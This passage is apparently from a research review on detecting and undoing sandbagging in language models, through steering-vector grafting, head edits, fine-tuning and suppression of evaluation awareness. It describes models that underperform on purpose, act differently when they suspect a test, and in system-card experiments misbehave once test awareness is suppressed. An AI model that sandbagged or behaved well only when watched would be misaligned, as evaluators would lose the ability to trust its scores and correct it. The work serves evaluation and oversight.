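Reference-grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on every model, about as much as fine-tuning did. Random directions recovered nothing, and adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. Le and colleagues varied the number of pairs of honest and sandbagging runs on two models and found that the full 40 weren't needed, since two pairs recovered about 97% of the gap and five recovered all of it.

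The method also worked on locked models that another team had published. It recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on two password-locked versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% on a locked version of Gemma 2 9B.

### Why zeroing often fails

The lock seems to work like a switch with a threshold. In one locked Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average coordinate along v was −28 when the model was sandbagging and +68 when the prompt contained the password. Le and colleagues moved the coordinate from one value to the other in steps and measured the model's accuracy at each. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around 61% of the way across, and then levelled off. In terms of the coordinate, the middle of the rise is at

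**−28 + 0.61 × (68 + 28) ≈ 31**

Zeroing moves the coordinate from −28 to 0, and adding 40 moves it to 12, both still short of 31. Setting it to 68 puts it safely past the threshold. Zeroing works on models whose honest value is near 0, which probably explains why its results in the table range from 6% to 101%.

This explains the failures of zeroing better than those of addition. Adding 96 would also move the average coordinate to +68, so a large enough addition might also unlock the model. But an evaluator who has never seen the model behave honestly doesn't know how much to add. Le and colleagues left plain addition out of their eleven-model comparison, so it isn't clear how much of their success comes from setting the coordinate and how much from knowing the right target and layers.

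The choice of layers matters. On a locked Llama 3 8B, editing five well-chosen layers recovered the whole gap, editing five random layers recovered 74% of it, and editing every layer in the upper two-thirds of the model recovered only 45%. Editing too many layers apparently damages the calculation that produces the answer.

Reference-grafting needs no answer key, but it uses something close to one. To choose the layers, an evaluator compares the steered model's output with its honest output, which is nearly always correct. An evaluator with those honest answers could also fine-tune the model on them.

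### Where grafting stops working

The eleven-model results come from multiple-choice questions, where a single letter decides the score. Le and colleagues also locked four models' ability to write short Python programs by training them to copy a much weaker model's code when the password was missing. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap on three models that specialise in code, but only 39% on Qwen3 4B, a general model. The same edit also damaged Qwen3 4B, lowering the share of problems it solved with the password present by 22 points. The code locks may have been unusually easy to undo, because zeroing recovered more than 90% on two of the three specialised models.

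Results on prompt locks varied widely. Grafting recovered 91% of a large gap on Llama 3 8B but 24% on Llama 2 7B. On the other three models, the instruction to answer wrongly had lowered the score by 14 points or less, too little for the percentages to mean much. Reinforcement-learning locks behaved much like password locks when the model had to answer with a single letter. But in a version where the model wrote its answer freely, on three of the four usable training runs no graft both worked and kept the text fluent.

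A steering direction found with one kind of lock recovers little or none of the ability hidden by another. Across four models, the directions for prompt locks and password locks were almost at right angles. Grafting along a prompt-lock direction recovered about 0% of the gap on a password lock, and grafting along a password-lock direction recovered a small and erratic amount on a prompt lock. An evaluator who finds a direction by telling a model to sandbag therefore can't expect that direction to undo sandbagging that came from training.

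Ability was hardest to recover from circuit-broken models. On those that Le and colleagues built, grafting lowered the score slightly, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On another team's circuit-broken model, grafting appeared to recover 89% when measured only by the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and grafting recovered only 35% counting just the coherent text. On the same team's ordinary password-locked models, grafted text was as coherent as text written with the password, so the incoherence was specific to circuit breaking.

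### When one layer is enough

Tan and colleagues asked why a graft works at one layer and fails at another. Their explanation is that early layers write a signal to sandbag onto the direction v, and a later layer reads the signal and settles on an answer. A single edit should then work only between those two events:

**last write ≤ edited layer ≤ first commitment to an answer**

An edit fails if it comes before the last layer that writes the signal, because that layer writes it again. It also fails if it comes after the model has committed to the wrong answer, because that answer is already present in parts of the activation that the edit doesn't change.

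Editing one layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of the 33 models with prompt, password or reinforcement-learning locks, and the median recovery was 96%. It failed at every layer in the 15 circuit-broken models. The explanation predicts this failure, because every middle layer of a circuit-broken model rewrites the whole activation, leaving no interval between writing and committing.

The rule is only approximate. In one locked Llama 3 8B model, the write was strongest at layer 15 and the commitment came near layer 22, but single edits worked from layer 11 to layer 19. The layer with the strongest write still predicted the best layer to edit fairly well (correlation 0.84). An evaluator could use it to avoid searching every layer, but finding it requires the direction v, which in turn requires honest runs.

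To unlock the circuit-broken models, the researchers used a second method, context grafting. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer stores vectors (keys and values) for every token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Context grafting saves the vectors for the password and inserts them while the model answers a question without the password. The researchers prove that this gives exactly the same answer as putting the password in the prompt, so it is unsurprising that it recovered 100% of the gap on every password-locked and circuit-broken model.

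The more useful finding is that vectors made from wrong passwords also worked. The real password was a capitalised word and four digits between vertical bars. Vectors from a different word and number in the same format recovered almost all of the hidden ability, while dropping the bars from the real password lowered recovery to between 60% and 70%. The researchers' proof implies that typing the wrong password into the prompt would have had the same effect, even on the models that no single-layer edit had unlocked.

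### The missing honest sample

All of these grafts require runs in which the model performs honestly. With a test model, the researcher gets those runs by supplying the password, but anyone who has the password can run the whole evaluation with it and get the full score without steering. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar model has no password and may not know whether the model is sandbagging. Two to five honest runs would be enough to build the vector, but to get even one, the evaluator would already have to overcome any sandbagging.

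Le and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a small honest sample might be easier to get on a task other than the dangerous one. They locked models on two subjects, school science and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. Using a handful of honest and sandbagging runs on the science questions, they recovered about 90% of the gap on WMDP. That would be valuable if an evaluator could get a model to behave honestly on harmless questions.

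But the model has to sandbag on the harmless questions too, or there are no sandbagged runs to compare with the honest ones. A model that held back only on dangerous subjects would answer the science questions normally. Comparing those answers with its poor answers on WMDP would mix the difference between honesty and sandbagging with the difference between ordinary science and weapons.

An evaluator could also lock another copy of the model, find a steering direction in it, and apply that direction to the model being tested. Le and colleagues recovered 48% to 76% of the gap when they transferred directions between separately trained models with the same kind of lock, which would be enough to raise suspicion that a model is holding back. But the evaluator wouldn't know which kind of lock to use, and a direction from the wrong kind would probably recover almost none of the gap.

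Recovery was much lower without a known honest state. In one test, the researchers estimated the direction by calculating which change to the activation would make correct answers to the science questions more likely. Applying this direction on WMDP recovered about 28% of the gap.

### Using correct answers instead

*Activation Flow*, a later paper by the same three researchers, replaces the honest runs with correct answers. For each labelled question, the method sets a target in which the correct answer scores clearly above the others. It then looks for one vector that moves the model towards the targets on all the labelled questions. With 40 labelled questions, an exact fit memorised too much, averaging 92% on those questions and 61% on new ones. A version that keeps only the five most influential directions averaged 84% on the labelled questions and 85% on new ones. The method treats the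 resulting activations as if they were honest and uses them for a graft at a single layer.

Across six locked models, the graft raised accuracy on school science questions from 5% to 85%, while the honest models scored 92%. By the usual formula, it recovered (85 − 5) / (92 − 5), or about 92%, of the gap between the locked and honest models. A LoRA trained on the same 40 answers reached 88% accuracy, recovering about 95% of the gap. On a second set of science questions that neither method had trained on, the graft scored 68%, the LoRA 73% and the honest models 79%.

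So steering no longer needs the honest sample, but it now needs the same labelled answers as fine-tuning and does slightly worse with them. On one locked Mistral 7B, the new method did much better than an ordinary graft made from real honest runs, which left accuracy at 2%. With 40 labels, the new method reached 72% and LoRA 70%, though the LoRA results varied too much between sets of questions for the 2-point difference to be meaningful.

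Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, edit a different part of the model, the attention heads, which move information between tokens. They recorded each head's output on 400 questions, with an honest prompt and with one that encouraged wrong answers, then grouped heads whose outputs rose and fell together. Sandbagging weakened the links within these groups in all four models they tested. Their method sets the outputs of the heads that lost the most links to zero, but only at the last token of the prompt.

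They also trained small adjustments to these heads on correct answers. The table shows the MMLU accuracy, in percent, of models instructed to underperform.

| Model | No help | Five examples | Examples and zeroed heads | LoRA | Trained heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 19.4 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 57.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 56.1 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
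| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 47.1 | 74.5 | 76.8 |

Zeroing the heads raised every few-shot score, including by 27 points on Llama. This is better evidence for combining steering with a prompt than the IFEval results, because here the prompt already included solved examples. But on Mistral and Llama, training was far more effective than either steering or prompting. Training only the selected heads beat LoRA on all four models, by about 2 to 13 points, and its results varied less between runs.

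The head method didn't need the password for models that had one. But on the two published password-locked Mistral models, the simplest methods recovered about as much ability as this one, the most elaborate. Trained heads reached about 52% on both models. Putting five solved examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%, and writing the first words of the model's answer for it gave 57% and 50%. Zeroing the heads as well added at most about 1 point to either of these simpler methods.

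LoRA reached only 39% and 21% on the same models. Those scores are probably a poor guide to how well fine-tuning works, because they varied by about 11 points between runs. Le and colleagues also recovered at least 90% by fine-tuning their own password-locked models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that training on the task restored hidden performance more reliably than prompting did, in an exercise where one team hid sandbagging models and another had to find them.

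### Models that recognise a test

To sandbag strategically, a model has to detect that it is being tested. If steering could make it treat the test as ordinary use, it might stop sandbagging. An evaluator wouldn't need a sample of the model's honest performance to compute the contrastive vector, only prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe normal use, which are easy to write.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to behave differently in tests and then checked whether steering could remove the difference. They chose a harmless behaviour, writing type hints in Python code (optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds). They first trained the model on documents saying that it used type hints only during evaluations and that it knew a certain cue always meant a test. They then rewarded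 it for using type hints in test settings. The trained model used them more often in tests than in deployment, and steering made it act during a test as it would in deployment.

The steering vector came from the original model, before any of this training. This matters because an evaluator may well have an earlier version of a model but no honest behaviour from the current one. But the experiment measures whether the model adds type hints, which it can do in either setting. It doesn't show that steering would recover the score of a model that is holding back on a difficult test.

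A sentence in the prompt can have a larger effect than a steering vector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses another model trained to show a marker behaviour when it detects a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while steering had a weaker effect. Telling the model that it was in deployment worked much less well than denying that there was a test. The two statements are not equivalent, since a model can be in deployment and still face an evaluation.

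Prompting may become less reliable as models get better at spotting tests, since "this is not a test" is something a tester might write. Steering with a vector doesn't require putting such a sentence in the prompt. None of these experiments shows that this advantage exists in practice, but the possible advantage is a reason to keep testing vectors on models that ignore such sentences.

Steering can reduce a model's ability to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that editing three layers of Llama 3.1 8B made it worse at telling tests from deployment, while random vectors of the same size had no such effect. The same edits also lowered the model's general accuracy somewhat. If a model isn't sandbagging, making it less aware of the test can therefore only lower its score.

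### From recognising a test to holding back

*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a post from June 2026, reports an experiment on whether suppressing test recognition in a sandbagging model, Llama 3.1 8B, raises its score. The experiment began by finding a direction that separated test prompts from deployment prompts. On new wordings, the direction scored 0.81 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

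Steering with this vector had almost no effect on sandbagging. Accuracy on 300 WMDP questions changed by only 1.8 points between the strongest negative and strongest positive steering, no more than with 24 random vectors. At a later layer, accuracy changed by 11 points, but in the wrong direction and again by no more than with random vectors.

The author warns that the steering was gentle. Even at the highest strength used, it hardly changed the model's output on harmless prompts, so stronger steering might work. The choice of test model may matter more. This model was sandbagging because a prompt told it to answer badly, and it might still follow that instruction whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that decides to hold back because it has recognised a test might respond differently to steering.

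*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to uncover sandbagging on WMDP, with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers told the model to underperform, then strengthened or weakened features from a sparse autoencoder, including features associated with tests and with deliberate misrepresentation. Steering with some of these features recovered part of the lost accuracy, and more than steering with unrelated features did. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also recovered accuracy, which nobody could explain. Other features that were expected to help, such as one for accuracy and truthfulness, had little effect.

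Telling the model in the prompt that it was in deployment also worked, so the steering results don't show that an evaluator needed steering on this model. They don't show that the features worked because of what their labels describe, either. Steering with almost any feature might disrupt an instruction to answer wrongly, and an evaluator who tries enough features will find one that raises the score.

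### What developers have done with it

Developers do use steering to make models less likely to recognize tests, mainly to find out whether a model behaves well only when it suspects one. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the most detailed example. The model saw 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence before an inspection. More than 80% of the time, it said it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed various directions related to tests, some from sparse autoencoders and some from contrasting pairs of prompts.

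All of them reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Several also led to misbehaviour, usually in 5% or fewer of the scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. Ten random features of the same strength led to no misbehaviour, which makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero on a set about financial crime.

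An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to steering, and when steered it sometimes misbehaved at a higher rate than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model's awareness of being tested explained some, but not all, of its improvement during training.

These results show what the model chose to do, and it was already able to take every one of the actions, such as deleting a file. Anthropic also notes that steering may have slightly impaired the model's reasoning. In a test of behaviour, impaired reasoning might make the model misbehave more, which evaluators could mistake for a hidden tendency. In a capability test, it would lower the score and perhaps hide a real gain from steering.

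Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarizes the card's findings on this subject, steering to suppress the model's recognition of tests made it cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. For capability evaluators, this greater cooperation with misuse is the same sort of gain that the steering method CLAS produced on JailbreakBench.

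Anthropic reported that the later Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of test awareness, which the model did not always put into words. This makes steering more attractive, but its effect is harder to check. An evaluator can't confirm that steering has removed unspoken awareness by searching the model's reasoning for the word "test".

Suppressing a model's test awareness doesn't always reveal hidden behavior. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used the method from Hua and colleagues to check whether test awareness was distorting its measurements. On Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness hardly changed the rate of self-preserving answers. Increasing awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, so awareness could affect the result, but the unsteered model apparently had too little of it to matter. An evaluator could run the same check on a capability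 test. If increasing awareness lowers the score and suppressing it changes nothing, awareness probably isn't lowering the original score, provided the steering works as intended.

### Models trained to lose knowledge

A model can also score low because its developer has trained it to lose dangerous knowledge. This training may only hide the knowledge, so an evaluator needs to find out whether it is gone before anyone publishes the weights. Che and colleagues (2025) tested this by attacking such models with prompts, activation edits and weight changes. Activation edits could bring back some of the knowledge, but fine-tuning was generally more effective, and a short run was enough to undo the best removal methods.

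The results of their attacks on activations and weights also helped predict how well new prompt attacks would do, though they tended to overestimate it. An evaluator could therefore use a steered or fine-tuned score as a rough upper estimate of what people with only prompts might achieve. Fine-tuning needs a further check, because a model could learn the missing facts from the training examples instead of recovering them.

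A model may still have an ability that neither grafting nor fine-tuning recovers. Le and colleagues' circuit-broken models scored within 4 points of the original models when given the password. Without it, neither method recovered more than a fifth of the gap, so an evaluator who didn't know about the password could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

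## Is a gain from steering better evidence of existing ability than a gain from fine-tuning?

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget its knowledge of dangerous pathogens. An evaluator fine-tunes it on a thousand questions and answers about them, and the score goes back up. The model may have kept the knowledge, or it may have relearned it from the thousand answers. If adding a single vector to the model's activations had raised the score by as much, it would seem safer to conclude that the model had the knowledge all along. Steering might then be worth doing even when it raises the score no more than fine-tuning does, because the gain would be better evidence of existing ability.

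The argument rests on three claims:

1. Fine-tuning can teach a model a task, as well as bring out what it already had.
2. A steering vector holds too little information to teach much.
3. If the vector didn't supply the ability, a higher score shows that the model already had it.

Each claim is partly true. But the argument that a gain from steering is better evidence of existing ability relies on steering being a small change, and prompts and tiny LoRAs can be smaller than steering vectors.

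### What fine-tuning teaches

How much fine-tuning teaches a model seems to depend on how much data it uses. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* tested methods similar to ICM, in which a base model labels its own training questions. With about 2,000 examples, fine-tuning on these self-made labels gave 91% to 99% of the gain from correct labels. A model's own labels can't contain knowledge it lacks, so most of the gain at that size was probably elicitation. With around 30,000 examples, training on correct labels gained about 10 points more, and training on self-made labels mostly didn't keep up. The post attributes this to larger runs teaching the model something new, which is plausible, but more correct labels might also bring out existing ability more fully.

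So a gain from a short fine-tuning run is decent evidence of existing ability, and steering has less of an advantage over fine-tuning than is assumed in the argument.

### How much fits in a vector

A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 8 kilobytes. That is tiny next to a model, but it is enough to store more than a thousand words of English, which can teach a reader quite a lot.

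Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure prompts, training data and adapters on one scale. They define the complexity of a task, at a given score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score using the model. The model's weights don't count toward this length, but any prompt, data or adapter the program needs does. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, whereas the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. The steering vector above is 15 times as long as that program.

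Prompts usually did best among the shortest programs, small training sets did best at medium lengths, and LoRA did best only at the longest. These lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. Still, if a small change is good evidence that the ability was already there, a gain from a short prompt is better evidence than a gain from a steering vector.

A trained vector can teach a model a new fact. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on the distances and compass directions between real cities and one hidden behind a codename, such as "City 12345". They then tested whether the model could name the city and answer other questions about it. A trained vector, added only where the codename appeared, did at least as well as LoRA. The model can't have known beforehand which city the codename stood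 for, so the vector taught it that fact. But everything else it needed to know about the city was already in the weights. Whether this counts as teaching or eliciting depends on whether the evaluator cares about the codename's meaning or the knowledge of the city.

Wang and colleagues also examined what LoRA adapters trained at a single layer had learned. They recorded what the adapter added to the model's activations at 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On most tasks, nearly all the additions lay along a single line. Their average, used as a fixed steering vector, reproduced much of LoRA's effect, though less reliably. In these cases fine-tuning had more or less found a steering vector, so there is little reason to treat the two gains as different kinds of evidence.

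### Counting what training put in

Evaluators can try to measure how much a model learned in training instead of guessing from the method. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that they can compute from an ordinary supervised fine-tuning run.

It uses the fact that a model's surprise at an answer can be counted in bits. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/4, the surprise is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. If it is certain of the correct answer, the surprise is 0. Excess description length (EDL) is the total surprise during the first pass through the training data, minus what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

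**EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n·L**

Here pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, after training on the i − 1 examples before it. L is the model's average surprisal on new questions after training on all n examples. The difference estimates how much the model learned that helps it with new questions.

In one of their toy examples, a single label is enough for a model to go from guessing to perfect accuracy. The model can solve every question on a four-choice test but has no information about which of four labelling schemes the test uses. On the first question, it gives each letter a probability of 1/4, so its loss on the correct letter is 2 bits. That letter identifies the scheme, so the loss is zero on the remaining 99 training questions and on new questions after training. EDL is therefore 2 − 100 × 0 = 2 bits, while accuracy rises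 from 25% to 100%.

Now suppose the model knows none of the answers and has to learn 100 separate facts, one from each training question, and the test covers the same facts. If the labels are random instead, there is nothing to learn. The three cases compare as follows, in bits.

| What the model lacks | Surprise in the first pass | Finished model's surprise on 100 new examples | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
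| The labelling scheme | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 separate facts | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Nothing learnable (random labels) | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The first two models reach the same perfect score, but one absorbed a hundred times as much information. *Bits That Count* (2026) found the same pattern in real models, where eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues also taught a model a related skill in advance, such as multiplication in another notation. Learning the target task then took 10 to 100 times less information, which suggests that the measure depends on what the model has already learned.

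They also report that eliciting and teaching need adapters of different sizes. Small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once they had to absorb about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained number when eliciting, and more than 1 bit per number when teaching. If a steering vector could absorb 1 bit per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers could hold the answers to about 2,000 four-choice questions. A fixed push probably can't store answers that efficiently, but the vector's size alone doesn't rule that out.

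EDL depends on the training method, so an evaluator can't compare values from two different set-ups. It also covers only supervised training, while most of the impressive steering results on mathematics come from reinforcement learning. And it measures improvement in prediction, however the model achieves it. Despite these limits, an evaluator who wants to know whether fine-tuning taught or elicited an ability can compute EDL from the fine-tuning run, without steering the model.

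### Thirteen numbers

Another approach is to shrink the fine-tuning update until it stops working. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) did this by training only a random selection of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A steering vector's 4,096 numbers fall within that second range, so an equal gain from steering isn't evidence of anything special about activations.

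Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went smaller with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix W as follows:

**W becomes W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ**

U, Σ and V describe the few strongest directions of the original matrix, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices can share. Training just 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked solutions, also with 13 numbers, reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suspect this is because supervised training has to fit every detail of a solution's wording, whereas a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which indicates whether the answer was right.

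As with other gains on GSM8K, the size of this one depends on the starting score. The paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the same model before training, taken from earlier work with a different set-up. Measured from that score, the gain from training the 13 numbers would be about 3 points. The results on harder problems are stronger. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from tuning all 7.6 billion weights.

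It seems unlikely that 26 bytes taught a model mathematics. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by giving longer answers. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems before, so some of the gain could come from recall.

Other model families gain much less. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models. With reinforcement learning, the base model Qwen2.5 7B gained 6.9 points on MATH500 from training four numbers, 16.9 from training 256, and 28.5 from a LoRA with 81 million. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B gained at most 1.9 points from four numbers or fewer. These figures come from sampled answers, which overstate the gain from any method that makes a model less random. When the models always chose the most likely token, training four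 numbers or fewer added an average of only 1.1 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH500 across the four model families.

The search method also mattered. Adjusting the same two numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 7B's MATH500 score by 2.2 points, while a method that tries values and models the results raised it by 7.1. So a tiny update that works is good evidence that the model needed very little change. If a tiny update fails, the search may just have missed a good setting, or the model may need a larger update.

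A gain from a LoRA can be evidence of existing ability, just as a gain from a steering vector can, and it is stronger evidence if the LoRA is smaller than the vector. A LoRA with 13 parameters is about 300 times smaller than a vector with 4,096.

### What the vectors change

If trained vectors only bring out existing ability, their effects inside the model should look like nudges. Sinii and colleagues checked this for reward-trained vectors. The last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math 7B clearly fits, since it mostly makes the model start its response with "To".

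The vector one layer earlier reaches about 37% on the six benchmarks, compared with 29% for the last layer. It works mainly through the part of the final layer that processes each token separately (the MLP), and hardly changes attention. It also favours "To", but it continues to affect the rest of the answer. In one case it replaced "solution" with "calculations", which may have stopped the model from finishing too early. It also promotes line breaks and the markers that begin comments in code, which often come before mathematical working, but none of these effects amounts to mathematical knowledge.

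Vectors trained on base models gave the instruction-trained versions 55% to 94% of the gain from vectors trained on those versions. This suggests that the vectors act on something the related models share.

But the best single vectors are in the middle layers, and how they work is still unclear. Vectors at different layers also don't seem to make the same underlying change to the activations, because the effect of an early vector becomes almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers as it passes through the model. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no single attention head explained the gain from steering at the second-to-last layer.

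The accuracy results can't show whether the ability already existed. Sinii and colleagues found that their steering vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K. They took this as a sign of existing skill, but only under the "working assumption" that a vector can amplify features and not create them, which is what the evaluator wants to test.

### Small changes can still learn tricks

A small update can't memorise many answers, and there is now a proof of how this limits overfitting. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive a minimum for a trained model's accuracy on new questions. When the evaluator samples many answers to each training question, it comes to roughly

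**accuracy on new questions ≥ accuracy on training questions − √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)**

where C is the size of the update in bits, m is the number of training questions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Take 10,000 questions and a 5% chance of failure. For 13 numbers at 16 bits each, C is 208 and the penalty is about 9 points. For an uncompressed vector of 4,096 numbers, C is 65,536 and the penalty is over 150 points, so the formula guarantees nothing. An evaluator would need nearly 2.9 million questions to bring it down to 9 points. An ordinary steering vector is therefore too big for this argument unless someone compresses it heavily.

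The guarantee also holds no matter how the update was found. Zhu and colleagues first trained a large LoRA with reinforcement learning, then trained a tiny update to imitate it. The tiny updates kept 84% to 97% of the large LoRAs' accuracy on tasks including mathematics and programming. A small update can take a lot of training to find, so its size doesn't show that an ability was easy to reach.

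A gain that holds up on new questions can still come from a trick. Suppose the longest option is usually right on a badly written multiple-choice test. The rule "choose the longest" takes a few bits to store, and it would raise the score on new questions written the same way. Answer formats also take few bits to learn, which is why Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself when computing EDL. The smaller the update, the more an evaluator should suspect something this simple. A second test of the same ability, with different wording and a different answer format, would catch many of these cases.

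The case for steering is strongest when the vector comes from data without correct answers. Mack and Turner, for instance, found a vector using one arithmetic prompt and no answer, and it greatly improved accuracy on similar problems. The answers can't have come from the vector's training data. Using labelled questions to pick the best of 50 such vectors adds at most log₂ 50 bits of information from the labels, which is under 6. A gain from such a vector is therefore better evidence of existing ability than a gain from fine-tuning on a thousand answers. But a gain from instructing the model to reason step by step would be just as convincing, because that instruction contains no answers either.

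### When the difference matters

If the threat is that someone downloads the weights and misuses them, it often matters little whether the ability was elicited or taught, because a misuser can fine-tune too. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, judging whether an evaluator's efforts show the most that human misusers could achieve involves comparing the evaluator's labour and skills with the misusers'. Redwood Research also counts optimising a prompt or a layer inside the model as fine-tuning, which would include a trained steering vector.

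The distinction between eliciting and teaching can still help evaluators estimate the resources someone would need. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability, whereas teaching one takes more information. But if that information is in a free dataset, teaching takes few resources too. For open-weight models, Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a more useful measure, which is how much shorter the shortest program for a dangerous task becomes once someone has the weights. This measures how much the weights help without requiring anyone to decide whether the rest of the work is eliciting or teaching.

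Whether an ability already exists or has to be taught matters more when only the developer can train the model. Users can't prompt the deployed model to use an ability that only fine-tuning could teach, and the model can't use it on its own initiative, but either could happen with a latent ability. The distinction also matters when evaluators suspect sandbagging. The developer has a reason to distrust the model's other test results if it could already have answered the questions it failed, but not if it had to learn the answers.

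The clearest case is the model trained to forget about pathogens. The developer needs to know whether the safeguard removed the knowledge or only hid it. Fine-tuning can help to answer this if the evaluator splits the facts into two sets, neither of which gives away the other, then trains on the first and tests on the second. Suppose the original model scored 70% on the second set and the safeguarded one scores 25%, no better than guessing. If training on the first set raises the second score to 60%, the training data can't have supplied those answers, so at least (60 − 25) / (70 − 25), or about 78%, of what the safeguard seemed to remove was only hidden. The same gain from a steering vector trained on the first set would be no better evidence than a gain from a LoRA of any size, because the split keeps the answers out of the training data. If the score stays at 25%, the knowledge may be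 gone, or it may be hidden as thoroughly as it was in the circuit-broken models, where neither fine-tuning nor grafting recovered much.

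## How far can a steered score be trusted?

Keeping some of the facts out of the training data shows where a model's answers came from, but not whether the steered score is accurate. Steering can make the score too low by damaging the model, or too high by favouring answers that happen to earn marks.

Damage from steering often matters little, because the evaluator also has the unsteered score and can report the higher of the two. It matters more when the same steering vector both unlocks an ability and impairs it. In the earlier example, a model scores 30 while sandbagging but could score 80. If a vector stops the sandbagging but also lowers the model's score by 15 points, the steered score is 65, which is much closer to 80 than the unsteered score is. But if stricter safeguards are required from 70, the evaluator will still wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need them.

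### Scores that are too low

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how strongly one can steer with a contrastive vector before the model loses too much accuracy elsewhere. The tests covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and making things up. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering had the most effect, then the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, by more than a set number of points. Raj then tested these fixed settings on new questions.

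Steering each behaviour up and down on four models gives 56 cases. With a 1-point limit, 32 of them had no available strength that was both useful and safe enough. Of the settings for the other 24 cases, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 of the 24 (37.5%) did so and stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 settings (72.7%) passed both tests, and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 (76.8%) did.

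Some of the failures at 1 point may be statistical, as Raj acknowledges. A setting passes only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is within the limit. Suppose an edit changes the result on 5% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. It does no net harm, but the interval still extends below zero by about

**1.96 × √(0.05 / 1,500) ≈ 0.011**

That is 1.1 points, so the setting fails.

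The results on GSM8K, which Raj hadn't used to choose the settings, are more worrying. Under the 3-point settings, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. The test had only 64 questions, and in 42 of the 56 cases the change could have been due to chance, but an average drop that large is hard to dismiss. The drop also means an evaluator can't measure the damage on MMLU and add it back to a steered score on hacking tasks.

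Raj steered behaviour rather than ability, so the 72.7% figure doesn't estimate how often a vector that raises a test score will hold up. Steering a model away from refusing is the closest match to an evaluator's work. When Raj did this to Llama 3.1 8B and let it write freely, the model failed to finish its answers to 7 of 24 prompts, even with 4,096 tokens available.

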